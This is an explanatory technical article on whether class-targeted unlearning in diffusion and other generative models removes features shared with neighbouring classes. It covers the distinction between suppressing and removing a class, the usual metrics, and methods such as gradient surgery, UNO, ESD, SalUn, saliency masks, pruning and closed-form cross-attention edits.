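# Whether class-targeted unlearning in generative models removes features shared with other classes

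## What does it mean to remove a class from a generative model?

Class-targeted unlearning means editing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces one chosen class of output, while the other classes stay as they were. A generative model is a neural network that has learned the statistics of a large collection of images, text or sound and can produce new examples that resemble it. Many are conditional, meaning the user asks for a particular kind of example with either a fixed label ("horse") or a written prompt ("a horse in a field"). Researchers usually call a class named in a prompt a "concept". If horses were the chosen class, a successfully edited model would no longer draw them but would still draw donkeys, castles and trucks on request.

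*A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for unlearning to privacy law, which can oblige a developer to withhold personal information that a model has learned, and to copyright, since models sometimes reproduce protected text and pictures from their training data. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) starts from harms such as fake nude pictures of real people. Few people want a model to forget horses or airplanes, but researchers use such classes to test unlearning methods. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) uses only object categories because benchmarks and automatic detectors are most mature for them.

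The most obvious way to remove a class is to delete its pictures from the training data and retrain the model. Heng and Soh point out that this means filtering billions of images and repeating the whole training run for every new request. The alternative is to edit the finished model, and they cite earlier work that did this with older kinds of image generator, for instance to remove watermarks. Two 2023 papers applied the idea to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* adjusted the model's weights using no training pictures except those it could generate itself. Heng and Soh targeted fixed classes as well as prompts. They adapted methods from continual learning, a field that tries to stop networks from losing old skills as they learn new ones, to make a network lose a chosen skill.

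Most of the features in a picture of a horse also appear in a picture of a donkey, such as four legs, a coat, a long face and a field. An edit meant to remove horses might also remove these features from donkeys. Or it might leave them in place, in which case the model would still have much of what it needs to generate horses again.

### One network, many classes

Most of the direct evidence concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing the noise in small steps, often fifty, sometimes a thousand. The forward process, which turns a picture into noise, is fixed in advance, and the network learns only the reverse process (see the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026).

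Take a training picture $x_0$, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values, and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation that Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025) use in *Diffusion Models*, the blend at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At the first steps the picture is almost intact and at the last it is static. The network receives the blend, the step number and the condition $c$ (the label or prompt), and outputs an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. Training reduces the squared error $\|\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$. Nothing in that formula is about horses. The network gets good at horses because information about how horses look helps it separate noise from a half-ruined picture with the label "horse".

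Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise and at each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains after noising step $t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise.

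The models in Heng and Soh's experiments receive the condition as a vector, a list of numbers, in three different ways. Their model for handwritten digits has ten extra inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Their small diffusion models use the label to rescale and shift the signals inside each block of the network. Stable Diffusion runs the prompt through a text encoder, and its cross-attention layers then mix the encoded words into the image being generated.

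Samplers usually exaggerate the effect of the condition, by a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the label with a blank at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. The sampler then computes both predictions and pushes along the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon_\lambda = \hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \lambda\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{label}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

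With $\lambda=0$ the label has no effect, with $\lambda=1$ it has the effect it had in training, and larger values make the pictures more typical of the class and less varied. The difference in brackets is roughly what the word "horse" adds. But the model also learned its blank-label prediction partly from horse pictures, so an edit that only removes the difference can leave much of what the model learned about horses.

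The experiments also use two older designs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that a code drawn from that distribution decodes into a sensible picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents diffusion as a related design in which the encoder is the fixed noising process. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Conditional versions of both designs also take the class label as an input.

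In all of these designs, a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produces every class. According to Ho and Salimans, an unconditional diffusion model becomes class-conditional with a single modification, giving the network the label as an additional input. The network has no separate module for horses that could be removed. In *PECKER*, Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026) say diffusion models are hard to edit partly because each concept is spread over many connected layers. Another reason is that the network learned to predict noise, and it is hard to tell which part of a noise prediction belongs to which class.

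### What horses and donkeys have in common

Pictures of donkeys and horses train the same weights, so one would expect the network to reuse whatever works for both. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) observed something similar in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They added a measured amount of noise to photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and used a diffusion model to remove it. With a little noise, only details changed. At a threshold about halfway through the noising process, the class changed abruptly, but parts of the original picture remained. For example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights.

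An image classifier processed 10,000 photographs and their regenerated versions, and its internal activations were compared layer by layer. Around the threshold, the final class scores stopped matching. The early layers, which respond to local detail, still matched and now agreed better than any others. However, the diffusion model in this experiment had no labels, and the layer comparison comes from a separate classifier. The result is therefore good evidence that pictures of different classes can reuse the same parts, but weaker evidence about where a conditional model represents them.

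Wang and colleagues recorded activations, the signals that pass between layers, in a cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a conditional model. They measured the share of horse activations that lay close to those of some related concept, where "close" meant no farther than the median distance between horse activations themselves. The share was 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle. However, mare alone gives 0.78 of the horse figure, and a mare is a horse. Adding pony brings it to 0.81, and adding five more neighbours doesn't change it. Horses clearly share a region with related concepts, but this number doesn't show how much of it they share with donkeys in particular.

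The forget class is the class that the edit should remove, here horse. The retain classes are all those the model should still produce, and a neighbouring class is a retain class that resembles the forget class in meaning or in the model's activations, such as donkey or zebra. A shared feature is a property, together with the model's internal representation of it, that the model uses for the forget class and at least one retain class, such as legs, a coat or a grassy field. A class-specific feature is one the model uses only for the forget class. It is hard to name one for horse, since donkeys also have manes and hooves, and camels also have long faces. Horses may differ from other animals mostly in their proportions and combination of features, which would leave little specific to horses for an edit to remove.

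### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

Ma and colleagues state the goal of class-targeted unlearning in terms of distributions. They choose a "cover class" from the retain classes to replace the forget class. After the edit, requests for the forget class should yield images distributed like real images of the cover class, while requests for each retain class should still match real images of that class. In their experiments, requests for airplanes yield automobiles or birds. Heng and Soh instead push outputs for the forgotten class towards pure noise. Both goals concern only what the model generates for a given label, so a model could meet either one perfectly and still retain everything needed to generate an airplane.

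An edit has suppressed a class if the model does not output it under ordinary requests, regardless of what the model still encodes. The edit has removed the class if the model no longer holds the information needed to produce it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an edit can work. It can redirect the influence of the prompt and leave the underlying knowledge alone, or it can lower the model's likelihood of generating the concept at all. Looking at the pictures will not settle which has happened, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so both mechanisms would yield a neat picture of something else. After one edit they tested, a classifier's recognition of the erased concept fell to 4.4% under ordinary prompts, but it rose to 71.2% when they searched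 for an input that would bring the concept back, which looks a lot like suppression without removal. Often no search is necessary. Wang and colleagues describe edited models that still draw a horse when the prompt mentions a jockey at the racetrack but leaves out the word "horse". Because of this kind of leakage, Feng and colleagues object to any definition of unlearning that refers only to prompts naming the concept.

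A different standard compares the edited model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget class. Research on classifiers has an exact version of it, which Feng and colleagues give as

$$\text{Dis}\big(\Pr(\text{edited model})\,\|\,\Pr(\text{retrained model})\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Training is random, so each side of the comparison is a distribution over possible models, and the method succeeds if the distance between the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$.

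Matching the retrained reference and removing the class are different goals. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the retrained reference as the ideal for deleting particular training examples, but describes class unlearning as removing all knowledge pertaining to the class. A model trained on donkeys and zebras but never on horses would still need to represent legs and coats, so it would have a fair share of the features that make up a horse. Removing the class in the strictest sense could therefore require more than matching a model that never learned it.

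Feng and colleagues reject retraining as a gold standard for generative models. They give three reasons, all concerning the removal of individual samples: retraining takes too much computation, separate runs produce different models, and the remaining data may resemble the deleted data so closely that the retrained model generalises to it anyway. Computation is a serious obstacle for a large text-to-image model but much less so for a small one. The point about resemblance also applies to classes, but there it seems less an objection than the effect to measure, such as how much a model can learn about horses from donkeys. A practical problem is that a model trained without a "horse" label can't respond to that label. When Heng and Soh trained a reference model on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they reported the image quality of those nine and gave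 no score for the class they left out.

### Three fates of a shared feature

Suppose an edit has worked, in the sense that the label "horse" no longer yields horses, and consider the legs.

The model may have lost the shared features for every class. When prompted for a donkey, it then generates a deformed one or something else. This collateral damage is the easiest of the three outcomes to see, but only if someone tests the model with a prompt for a donkey.

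The model may instead keep the leg features it uses for donkeys but lose the ability to use them for horses. It still draws a good donkey, but no request, however indirect, gets it to draw a horse with those features. Most people who ask for unlearning presumably want this.

Alternatively, unlearning the horse class may leave the model's features for legs intact and usable for generating a horse. The label "horse" then no longer works, but a prompt about jockeys still activates those features, or a short retraining on a few horse pictures brings the class back. Researchers call this retraining a relearning test.

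Whether a feature counts as cut off or still usable depends on how much retraining it takes to recover it. With enough horse pictures and training, any capable image model can learn horses, even if it has never seen one. The edited model's relearning speed should therefore be compared with that of a reference model retrained without horses. If the edited model learns horses much faster, something specific to horses probably survived the edit. If both take equally long, the features needed for donkeys are enough to explain the result. Recovery through retraining matters more when the weights are free to download, because anyone can retrain the model, whereas a company that runs it on its own servers can refuse retraining requests.

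### The usual measures

Unlearning accuracy is the share of requests for the forget class that no longer produce it. For example, an experimenter generates a batch of images with the label "horse", runs a classifier over them and calculates the share that it does not label as horses. Heng and Soh report a similar measure, the average probability that a classifier assigns to the forget class, where a lower value means more forgetting. For airplanes in CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.979 to 0.156 in one setting, compared with 0.1 if the classifier gave all ten classes equal probability. These scores measure suppression, but they don't show whether a feature is cut off or still usable, because the experimenter never requests the class indirectly.

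Retain accuracy is the share of requests for the retain classes that still yield the right class. Both names are also used for classifiers. *SalUn* (2023), for example, reports the two figures for an image classifier, where they measure how accurately the network labels pictures and do not directly measure its ability to generate them.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, usually generated and real ones. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features, and the experimenter computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set. The distance is

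$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and identical sets of images score 0. FID is sensitive to blur and loss of variety, which a classifier may miss. In the same setting of Heng and Soh's airplane experiment, the retain classes scored 9.67 before the edit and 9.08 after it, against 9.46 for the model trained on nine classes, so by this measure the edit did not harm them. Published values are worth checking, though. Ma and colleagues list an FID of 303.34 for a retrained model on CIFAR-10, which would mean that its images were extremely poor. The figure is probably a misprint or a score for the forget class.

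Retain accuracy and FID are normally averaged over all the retain classes, which can hide damage to any one of them. With a hundred retain classes, accuracy on donkeys could fall from 95% to zero and retain accuracy would drop by less than one point. Wang and colleagues score the neighbouring classes separately for this reason. CIFAR-10 lacks close neighbours for some of its classes. It contains horses but no donkeys, for example. Heng and Soh, and Ma and colleagues, both chose to remove its airplane class, whose nearest neighbours among the other nine are birds and ships.

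## How do edits to a model's weights suppress a class?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step the computer calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss (the training error) rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the other way. Most edits that suppress a class use the same machinery, but with two gradients. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, write them as

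$$g_f=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x),\qquad g_r=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the pictures of the forget class and $D_r$ for those of the retain classes. In a diffusion model $L$ is the squared error of the noise prediction. The model gets worse at horses when its weights move along $g_f$, and worse at the other classes when they move along $g_r$.

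If the two gradients were perpendicular, a small step could damage horses and leave donkeys alone. The cosine between them shows how far they are from that:

$$\cos\vartheta=\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two classes' loss gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mandal and Gottwald measured it in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with golden retrievers as the class to forget and labradors as the class to keep. It was about 0.8 before any unlearning. Their edit also trained the model to draw labradors under the golden retriever label, which may account for some of the similarity. Still, a step that harms one breed will clearly harm the other unless something prevents it. A direction that raises both losses is the closest thing in the weights to a shared feature, but only roughly, because the gradients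 change direction as the weights change.

### Training in reverse

The simplest edit is gradient ascent, which moves the weights up the forget gradient:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,g_f$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Feng and colleagues trace the method's use in text generators to 2023, and report that it becomes unstable in large models and often removes far more than intended.

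Gradient ascent has the same problem in image models, because squared error has no upper limit and so the procedure never stops by itself, however bad the model becomes at horses. The quickest way to ruin noise predictions for horse pictures is usually to damage the features they depend on most, and predictions for donkeys, dogs and trucks depend on many of the same features. When Mandal and Gottwald used gradient ascent on a small model of handwritten digits, the chosen digit disappeared in a fraction of a second, but FID worsened from 20.7 to 612 and the remaining digits became unrecognisable.

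An obvious fix is to alternate, taking one step up the forget gradient and one step down the retain gradient. This still left an FID of 267 on the digits, and on ImageNet both versions ruined the model. Alternating doesn't change the direction of the steps, so the ascent step still damages the shared features. The descent step repairs some of that damage, and the outcome depends on which step is larger.

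### Taking out the overlap

Gradient surgery changes the direction instead. It came from multi-task learning, where a network learns several skills and the gradient for one may point against the gradient for another. Bae and colleagues brought it to unlearning in 2023. Before each ascent step, their method subtracts from the forget gradient its projection on the retain gradient, meaning the part of it that lies along the retain gradient:

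$$\bar g_f=g_f-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\bar g_f$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first, the leg weight, matters for horses and for the other classes, and the second matters only for horses. Let $g_r=(5,0)$ and $g_f=(4,3)$. Both have length 5 and their dot product is 20, so the cosine is $20/25=0.8$, as for the retrievers. With $\eta=0.1$, plain ascent moves the weights by $(0.4,\,0.3)$. For small steps, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step. The horse loss therefore rises by about $4\times0.4+3\times0.3=2.5$, and the loss on the other classes rises by about $5\times0.4=2.0$.

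Surgery computes the projection, $\tfrac{20}{25}(5,0)=(4,0)$, and subtracts it, leaving $(0,3)$. The step is now $(0,\,0.3)$. The horse loss rises by 0.9 and the other loss doesn't change. The edit changes only the weight specific to horses and leaves the leg weight as it was.

Surgery slows forgetting, leaving only 0.9 of the original 2.5 units, or 36%. This fraction is $1-\cos^2\vartheta$, so at a cosine of 0.95 it would be about 10%. Surgery therefore slows forgetting most when the forget class shares most with the others. The protection also holds only for very small steps, because both gradients turn slightly as the weights move. Mandal and Gottwald found that this version still destroys the model without careful tuning of the learning rate.

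They propose projecting the other way round, descending the retain gradient after removing its overlap with the forget gradient:

$$\bar g_r=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_f\cdot g_f}\,g_f,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\bar g_r$$

In the example, $\bar g_r=(5,0)-\tfrac{20}{25}(4,3)=(1.8,\,-2.4)$, and the step is $(-0.18,\,+0.24)$.

| Update | Step (leg weight, horse-only weight) | Change in horse loss | Change in loss on other classes |
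|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (+0.40, +0.30) | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Surgery on the forget gradient | (0, +0.30) | +0.9 | 0 |
| Surgery on the retain gradient | (−0.18, +0.24) | 0 | −0.9 |

The horse loss in the last row does not change because the leg weight improves, which lowers the loss by 0.72, while the horse-only weight gets worse, which raises it by 0.72. This still counts as unlearning because the model keeps training on the other classes, with no benefit to horses, and over many steps horses fade. This version is slow, but Mandal and Gottwald report that it does not collapse. It is the clearest case so far for the question of shared features, because it actively maintains the legs.

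UNO, short for "unlearning via orthogonalization", adds a penalty that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle:

$$L_{\text{UNO}}=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}L(\theta,x)+\beta\cos^2\vartheta$$

With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary further training on the retain classes. The penalty moves the weights to a point where this training does less to preserve the forget class. Finding that point requires second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes with the weights and take extra time to compute. In the ImageNet experiment, one UNO step took about two and a half times as long as a surgery step. A variant, UNO-S, alternates UNO steps with surgery steps on the retain gradient.

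In Mandal and Gottwald's retriever experiment (they also tested digits and faces), after five steps, 70% of the images generated under the forget label were still golden retrievers with surgery, and practically none were with UNO. But UNO's penalty on the cosine between the retain and forget gradients had its effect almost at once. After three steps, the penalty was a hundred times smaller than the retain loss, and the cosine stopped falling while still well above zero. Surgery also lowered the cosine, without penalizing it. Perpendicular gradients would mean only that, at the current weights, a small step that improves labradors no longer helps golden retrievers. The two breeds may still use the same features, and UNO's training favors preserving those features because the main term of its loss is still the error on the retain classes.

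Other methods resolve the conflict between the forgetting and retaining gradients with bargaining rules from game theory or with constrained optimisation. Like gradient surgery, they assume that the weights can be changed in a direction that damages only the forget class. Such a direction may barely exist for horses, which share most of their features with other classes.

### Giving the label something else to draw

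A generator has to produce something for every input, and in a GAN, neighbouring random inputs should give similar pictures. Deleting one picture would leave a gap in the space of inputs. *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the generator to put a substitute picture in its place, and trains the discriminator to give the forgotten pictures a fixed low score, called a fake label. A second phase relearns the classes to keep. Most later work on class unlearning has the same two parts, a loss that redirects the label to be forgotten and a loss that preserves the other classes.

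Selective Amnesia, by Heng and Soh, arrives at redirection by way of a failure. They start from elastic weight consolidation, a continual-learning method that estimates how much each weight matters and penalises changes to the important ones. Reversed for one class, it gives this quantity to maximise:

$$-\log p(x_f\mid\theta,c_f)-\rho\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The left-hand term lowers the likelihood of the forget pictures $x_f$ under their label $c_f$. The sum penalizes moving each weight away from its original value $\theta_i^*$. The penalty is scaled by the Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how sensitive the model's fit is to that weight, and by $\rho$, which sets the overall strength. For VAEs and diffusion models, one can compute only a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood. When Heng and Soh used this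 method to make a VAE trained on handwritten digits forget zeros, the model still generated them, and the other digits got much worse even though the training included examples of them.

Their solution was to stop pushing the zeros down and to train the label "0" on something else. They choose a substitute distribution $q$, for instance pictures in which every pixel is random, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid c_f)}[\text{ELBO}(x\mid\theta,c_f)]-\rho\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c_r)}[\text{ELBO}(x\mid\theta,c_r)]$$

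ELBO is the lower bound, which is now safe to use because raising it does raise the likelihood. The last term trains the model on its own earlier pictures of the retain classes, so the method needs no original training data. Heng and Soh prove that a model which fits the substitute perfectly gives real pictures of the forget class a lower likelihood than before. The drop equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real pictures and the substitute, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, so the likelihood of horse pictures falls more when the substitute differs more from them.

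The theorem concerns the likelihood of a horse picture under the label "horse", but does not limit its likelihood under the label "donkey" or under a prompt about a racetrack.

The stiffness term matters more for shared features. Heng and Soh average $F_i$ over all classes, so in a model with ten equally common classes, a weight that matters equally to all ten gets ten times the stiffness of one that matters just as much but only to horses. The penalty directs the edit away from shared weights and towards class-specific ones, much as surgery does, but it uses one fixed number per weight instead of a fresh projection at every step. On CIFAR-10, with $\rho=10$, dropping the replayed pictures raised the FID of the retain classes from 9 to 126, so stiffness alone was not enough to protect them. Weakening the penalty by reducing $\rho$ to 1 doubled the FID and also left far more airplanes recognisable.

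ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), uses classifier-free guidance in reverse. It makes a frozen copy of the model, computes the difference between the predictions with and without the label, and takes it with a minus sign as the target for training:

$$\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)\;\leftarrow\;\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}}-s\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{label}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

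Both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy, and $s$ sets the strength. After training, the prompt "horse" steers the model away from whatever the prompt used to steer it towards. With $s=0$, the word would have no effect.

The difference in brackets includes legs, a coat and very likely a field, and ESD pushes away from all of it without separating shared features from specific ones. However, the target changes only for the horse prompt. The original loss has no term to preserve donkeys, so whether they are affected depends on how far the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model can still generate donkeys after an ESD edit aimed at horses. In Mandal and Gottwald's retriever test, raising the strength $s$ from 1 to 3 cut the time to suppress the class from 6.6 to 2.0 seconds but slightly worsened image quality, with FID rising from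 11.6 to 13.1. Ma and colleagues point out that ESD depends on guidance, so it does not carry over to diffusion models that work without it.

*SalUn* (2023) redirects by relabelling. In a classifier it gives each forget picture a random wrong label and trains on that. In a diffusion model it takes a noisy picture $x_t$ of a horse and trains the prediction under "horse" to match the prediction under some other label $c'$:

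$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')-\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2+\beta\,L(D_r)$$

When $x_t$ is almost pure noise, the label determines what the picture becomes, and this loss changes that outcome. The label hardly matters once $x_t$ is an almost finished horse, because the network can predict the rest from the image itself. Its predictions under "truck" and "horse" will already be close, so the loss changes them little. The edit therefore probably leaves the model's ability to finish a partly generated horse largely intact.

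Replacement can also have a single destination. Mandal and Gottwald's retriever experiment trains the network on labrador pictures under both labels:

$$L^R=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}L(\theta,x,c_f)+\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}L(\theta,x,c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the label of the replacement class and $D_t$ its pictures. The loss doesn't include the other 998 ImageNet classes. Pictures of those classes changed visibly after the edit, but they stayed in their class in the samples Mandal and Gottwald show. The method also worked with mopeds as the replacement. Redirecting one retriever to another lets the model reuse almost every feature, so there is little reason for the edit to change any of them. Generating a moped requires different features, but the model already has them, and the edit can connect the retriever label to them without removing the features for fur.

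Score Forgetting Distillation (2025) builds the swap into another procedure that developers may want anyway. Distillation speeds up a diffusion model by training a generator to imitate it in a single step, with the original model as the teacher. An auxiliary network learns to denoise the generator's current pictures, and so keeps track of what the generator produces. The generator then changes until the teacher and the auxiliary network agree. For the forget label, the method gives the teacher the label of a cover class. As Ma and colleagues write it, the loss depends on the disagreement

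$$Q=\hat x_{\text{teacher}}(z_t,c_{\text{cover}},t)-\hat x_{\text{aux}}(z_t,c_f,t)$$

where $z_t$ is one of the generator's pictures $x$ with noise added and each $\hat x$ is a guess at the clean picture. Up to a weighting that varies with the noise level, the loss is

$$(1-\xi)\,\|Q\|^2+Q^{\top}\big(\hat x_{\text{aux}}(z_t,c_f,t)-x\big)$$

with $\xi$ usually 1 or 1.2. For a retain class the formula is the same, except that both networks receive that class's own label. The procedure needs no real pictures. When $Q$ has shrunk to nothing, requests for airplanes give the teacher's automobiles.

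In Ma and colleagues' version, the generator starts as a copy of the full diffusion model, so it begins with everything that model had learned about horses, and no term in the loss penalises keeping it. A generator that started from random weights and was trained without horses would come close to a retrained reference, because it could learn about horses only from the other classes.

### Choosing which weights to change

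All these losses can run on the whole network or on a selected part of it. If the weights that encode horses were separate from those that encode donkeys, finding them would solve the problem. *SalUn* is best known for its attempt. It computes the forget gradient once, on the original model, and builds a mask $m$ that is 1 for weights with a large gradient and 0 for the rest:

$$m_i=\mathbb{1}\big(|g_{f,i}|\ge\tau\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla L)$$

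A binary mask assigns each weight a 1 or a 0, and only weights with a 1 change during unlearning. PECKER (Ma et al., 2026) adds such a mask to Score Forgetting Distillation. It applies the mask to updates for the forget class and lets updates for the retain classes change every weight. On CIFAR-10, the mask raised unlearning accuracy from 93.7% to 98.8% with almost no change in FID.

A large forget gradient marks a weight as important for horses, but a weight can be important for horses because it is important for every animal. In the example with two weights, $g_f=(4,3)$, so a threshold of 3.5 selects the leg weight and freezes the one that only horses use, when it should do the opposite.

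Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) defend masks like this theoretically in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, but they apply the threshold to the sum of the gradients of the forgetting and retaining losses. In the example, the sum is $-(4,3)+(5,0)=(1,-3)$. The entry for the leg weight is small because two large numbers nearly cancel. They prove that wherever this happens, a small enough change to that weight must improve one goal and harm the other. Freezing such weights avoids the conflict, so a mask on the combined gradient would freeze the leg weight and edit the other. The result explains why masking can work, but it does not cover a mask computed from the forget gradient alone.

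Their own method applies the idea to combinations of weights. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix, uses singular value decomposition to split it into independent directions, and discards the weak ones. If a direction carries a real signal but comes out weak, forgetting and retaining conflict along it. This method looks better suited to features, which are seldom confined to single weights. But like surgery, it leaves shared directions unchanged and does not separate them.

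PruneForget, by Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, removes parts of the network altogether. Pruning normally deletes groups of weights that contribute little, to make a model smaller and faster. Tai and colleagues score each group by a ratio:

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{uni}}(D_f)\|^2}{\|\nabla L(D_r)\|^2+\epsilon}}$$

The loss $L_{\text{uni}}$ measures how far the model's output on the forget class is from an uninformative output, which for a diffusion model is random noise. A group scores high if it matters for the forget class but little for the others. In the example, the leg weight would score $4/5=0.8$ and the horse-only weight would score far higher, so this is the only selection rule here that directly targets class-specific features. A preparatory round of training shrinks high-scoring groups. The pruning step then divides each group's usual importance by its score,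 so that high-scoring groups are pruned first. A final round of training raises the loss on the forget class and lowers it on the rest.

There is little evidence that the score helps in diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of the channels in each layer removed, PruneForget had an unlearning accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 97.9% for a baseline that pruned the original model with no unlearning step and 98.4% for a model retrained without the class and then pruned. The training that follows pruning was probably enough to suppress the class in every case. The score helped more when Tai and colleagues made a classifier unlearn random pictures. The average gap to the retrained reference was 0.06 points with the score and 0.73 points when all groups were treated alike. But a score that used only the forget gradient reached 0.07, so taking the retain classes into account made almost no difference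 in that test. The result might be different for a whole class, because random pictures have no features in common that the other pictures lack.

TRUST selects individual weights in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, object that the *SalUn* mask depends on errors in predicting noise, which have no direct connection with the concept. They instead generate a picture from the prompt and score how well the two match with CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with text. A weight counts as a "concept neuron" if the gradient of this score with respect to the weight is more than two standard deviations above the mean. They recompute the mask after every step because the set of important weights changes as soon as the edit begins.

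TRUST comes with two alternative losses. One penalises the number of concept neurons. That number changes in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth stand-in for it. The other makes the noise prediction less sensitive to the weights:

$$L_{\text{CSR}}=\beta\,\log\left|\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)}{\partial\theta}\right|+L_{\text{prev}}$$

$L_{\text{prev}}$ is the ordinary training error on concepts to preserve, for which Mansi and colleagues used a thousand everyday photographs. They added it because penalising only the number of concept neurons may cause unintended forgetting if many concepts share a weight. The method selects weights without checking their effect on other concepts, so a leg weight that affects the CLIP score for "horse" qualifies. Whether the model still generates donkeys with legs depends on how well the everyday photographs represent them.

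The two newest methods differ in whether they update their selection of weights during unlearning. Mansi and colleagues found that a fixed mask became outdated early in training. Tai and colleagues found that computing their score once, on the original model, gave results closer to the retrained reference than updating it did. Both findings may hold in their own settings, since Mansi and colleagues removed nudity from a text-to-image model, while Tai and colleagues removed random images from a classifier.

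### Solving for the attention weights

In Stable Diffusion, the words of the prompt enter the image network only through cross-attention. Two weight matrices in each such layer turn the embedding $c$ of a word (the vector that the text encoder produces for it) into a key $K=W_Kc$ and a value $V=W_Vc$. The image supplies a query $Q$ for each location, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

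where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The keys determine which parts of the image respond to which word, and the values determine what the word contributes there. Change what these matrices return for "horse" and the word will contribute something else.

Two methods from 2024, UCE (Unified Concept Editing) and RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure), do this without any training. A matrix is a linear map, so the best new matrix is the solution of a least-squares problem, which a computer finds in one calculation. With $W_0$ for the old matrix, $E$ for the embeddings to erase and $P$ for those to preserve, the problem is

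$$\min_W\sum_{e\in E}\|We-v_e^*\|^2+\sum_{c\in P}\|Wc-W_0c\|^2+\delta\,\|W-W_0\|^2$$

The target $v_e^*$ is what the old matrix returned for some harmless text, such as a blank prompt. The second sum holds the preserved words in place, and the small last term keeps the solution stable. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{e\in E} v_e^*e^{\top}+W_0C\Big)\Big(\sum_{e\in E} ee^{\top}+C\Big)^{-1},\qquad C=\sum_{c\in P}cc^{\top}+\delta I$$

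This is simple enough to show exactly how much a neighbour suffers. If $e$ is the only embedding to erase, the output for another word $d$ shifts by

$$(v_e^*-W_0e)\,\frac{e^{\top}C^{-1}d}{1+e^{\top}C^{-1}e}$$

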